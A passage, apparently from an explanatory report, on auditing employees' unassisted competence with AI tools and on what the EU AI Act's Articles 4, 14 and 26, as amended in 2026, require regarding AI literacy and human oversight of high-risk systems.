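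Records of how long people had each file open help the auditor detect low effort, but a manager could use them to discipline slow workers. The auditor should therefore hold the records, and the employer should promise in writing to use them only for the audit.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and on deployers, the organisations that use them. Some of the strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The insurance office's tool probably wouldn't count as high-risk, because the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not claims for flooded cellars.

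Three of the Act's articles concern the competence of people who work with AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, rewrote one of them and postponed the other two.

| Article | Duty | Applies from | Requires a test of competence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Providers and deployers must support the development of their staff's AI literacy. | 2 February 2025, with the current wording since 27 July 2026 | No |
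| 14 | Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No |
| 26 | Deployers must assign oversight of high-risk systems to competent people. | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No |

The December 2027 date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment. The August 2028 date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

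The European Commission's *Article 14* page is mainly about design. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, but an overseer who is aware of it can still miss errors, and the article does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

Article 26 is more relevant to an audit because it requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. It does not define competence or specify how a deployer should establish it. An employer could use an individual check as evidence that a particular overseer is competent, and an audit as evidence that overseers as a group remain competent. The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 14 and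 26, and these may give more detail. Article 26 also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. That notice concerns the AI system, so an employer who plans to audit staff should announce the audit separately.

Article 4 covers AI systems in general, not only high-risk ones. It originally required organisations to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. Legislators softened the duty partly because it was a burden on smaller companies. Even under the old wording, the European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers* said that employers did not have to measure their employees' knowledge of AI. AI literacy is also different from unassisted competence. A radiologist could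 understand exactly how an AI tool fails and still have become worse at reading scans without it.

Two publications suggest more than the law requires. Mondaq's *Artificial intelligence and human resources in the EU*, a legal commentary that predates the amendment, considers a short, documented competency test after training appropriate in most cases. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief, proposes a documented competence assessment for people who operate or oversee high-risk systems, with a review at least once a year and whenever the system changes. The brief advises against AI literacy certificates until researchers have developed validated ways to measure AI literacy, because certificates could encourage box-ticking and untested courses. It cites a review which found that the existing validated tests were designed for students and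 the general public.
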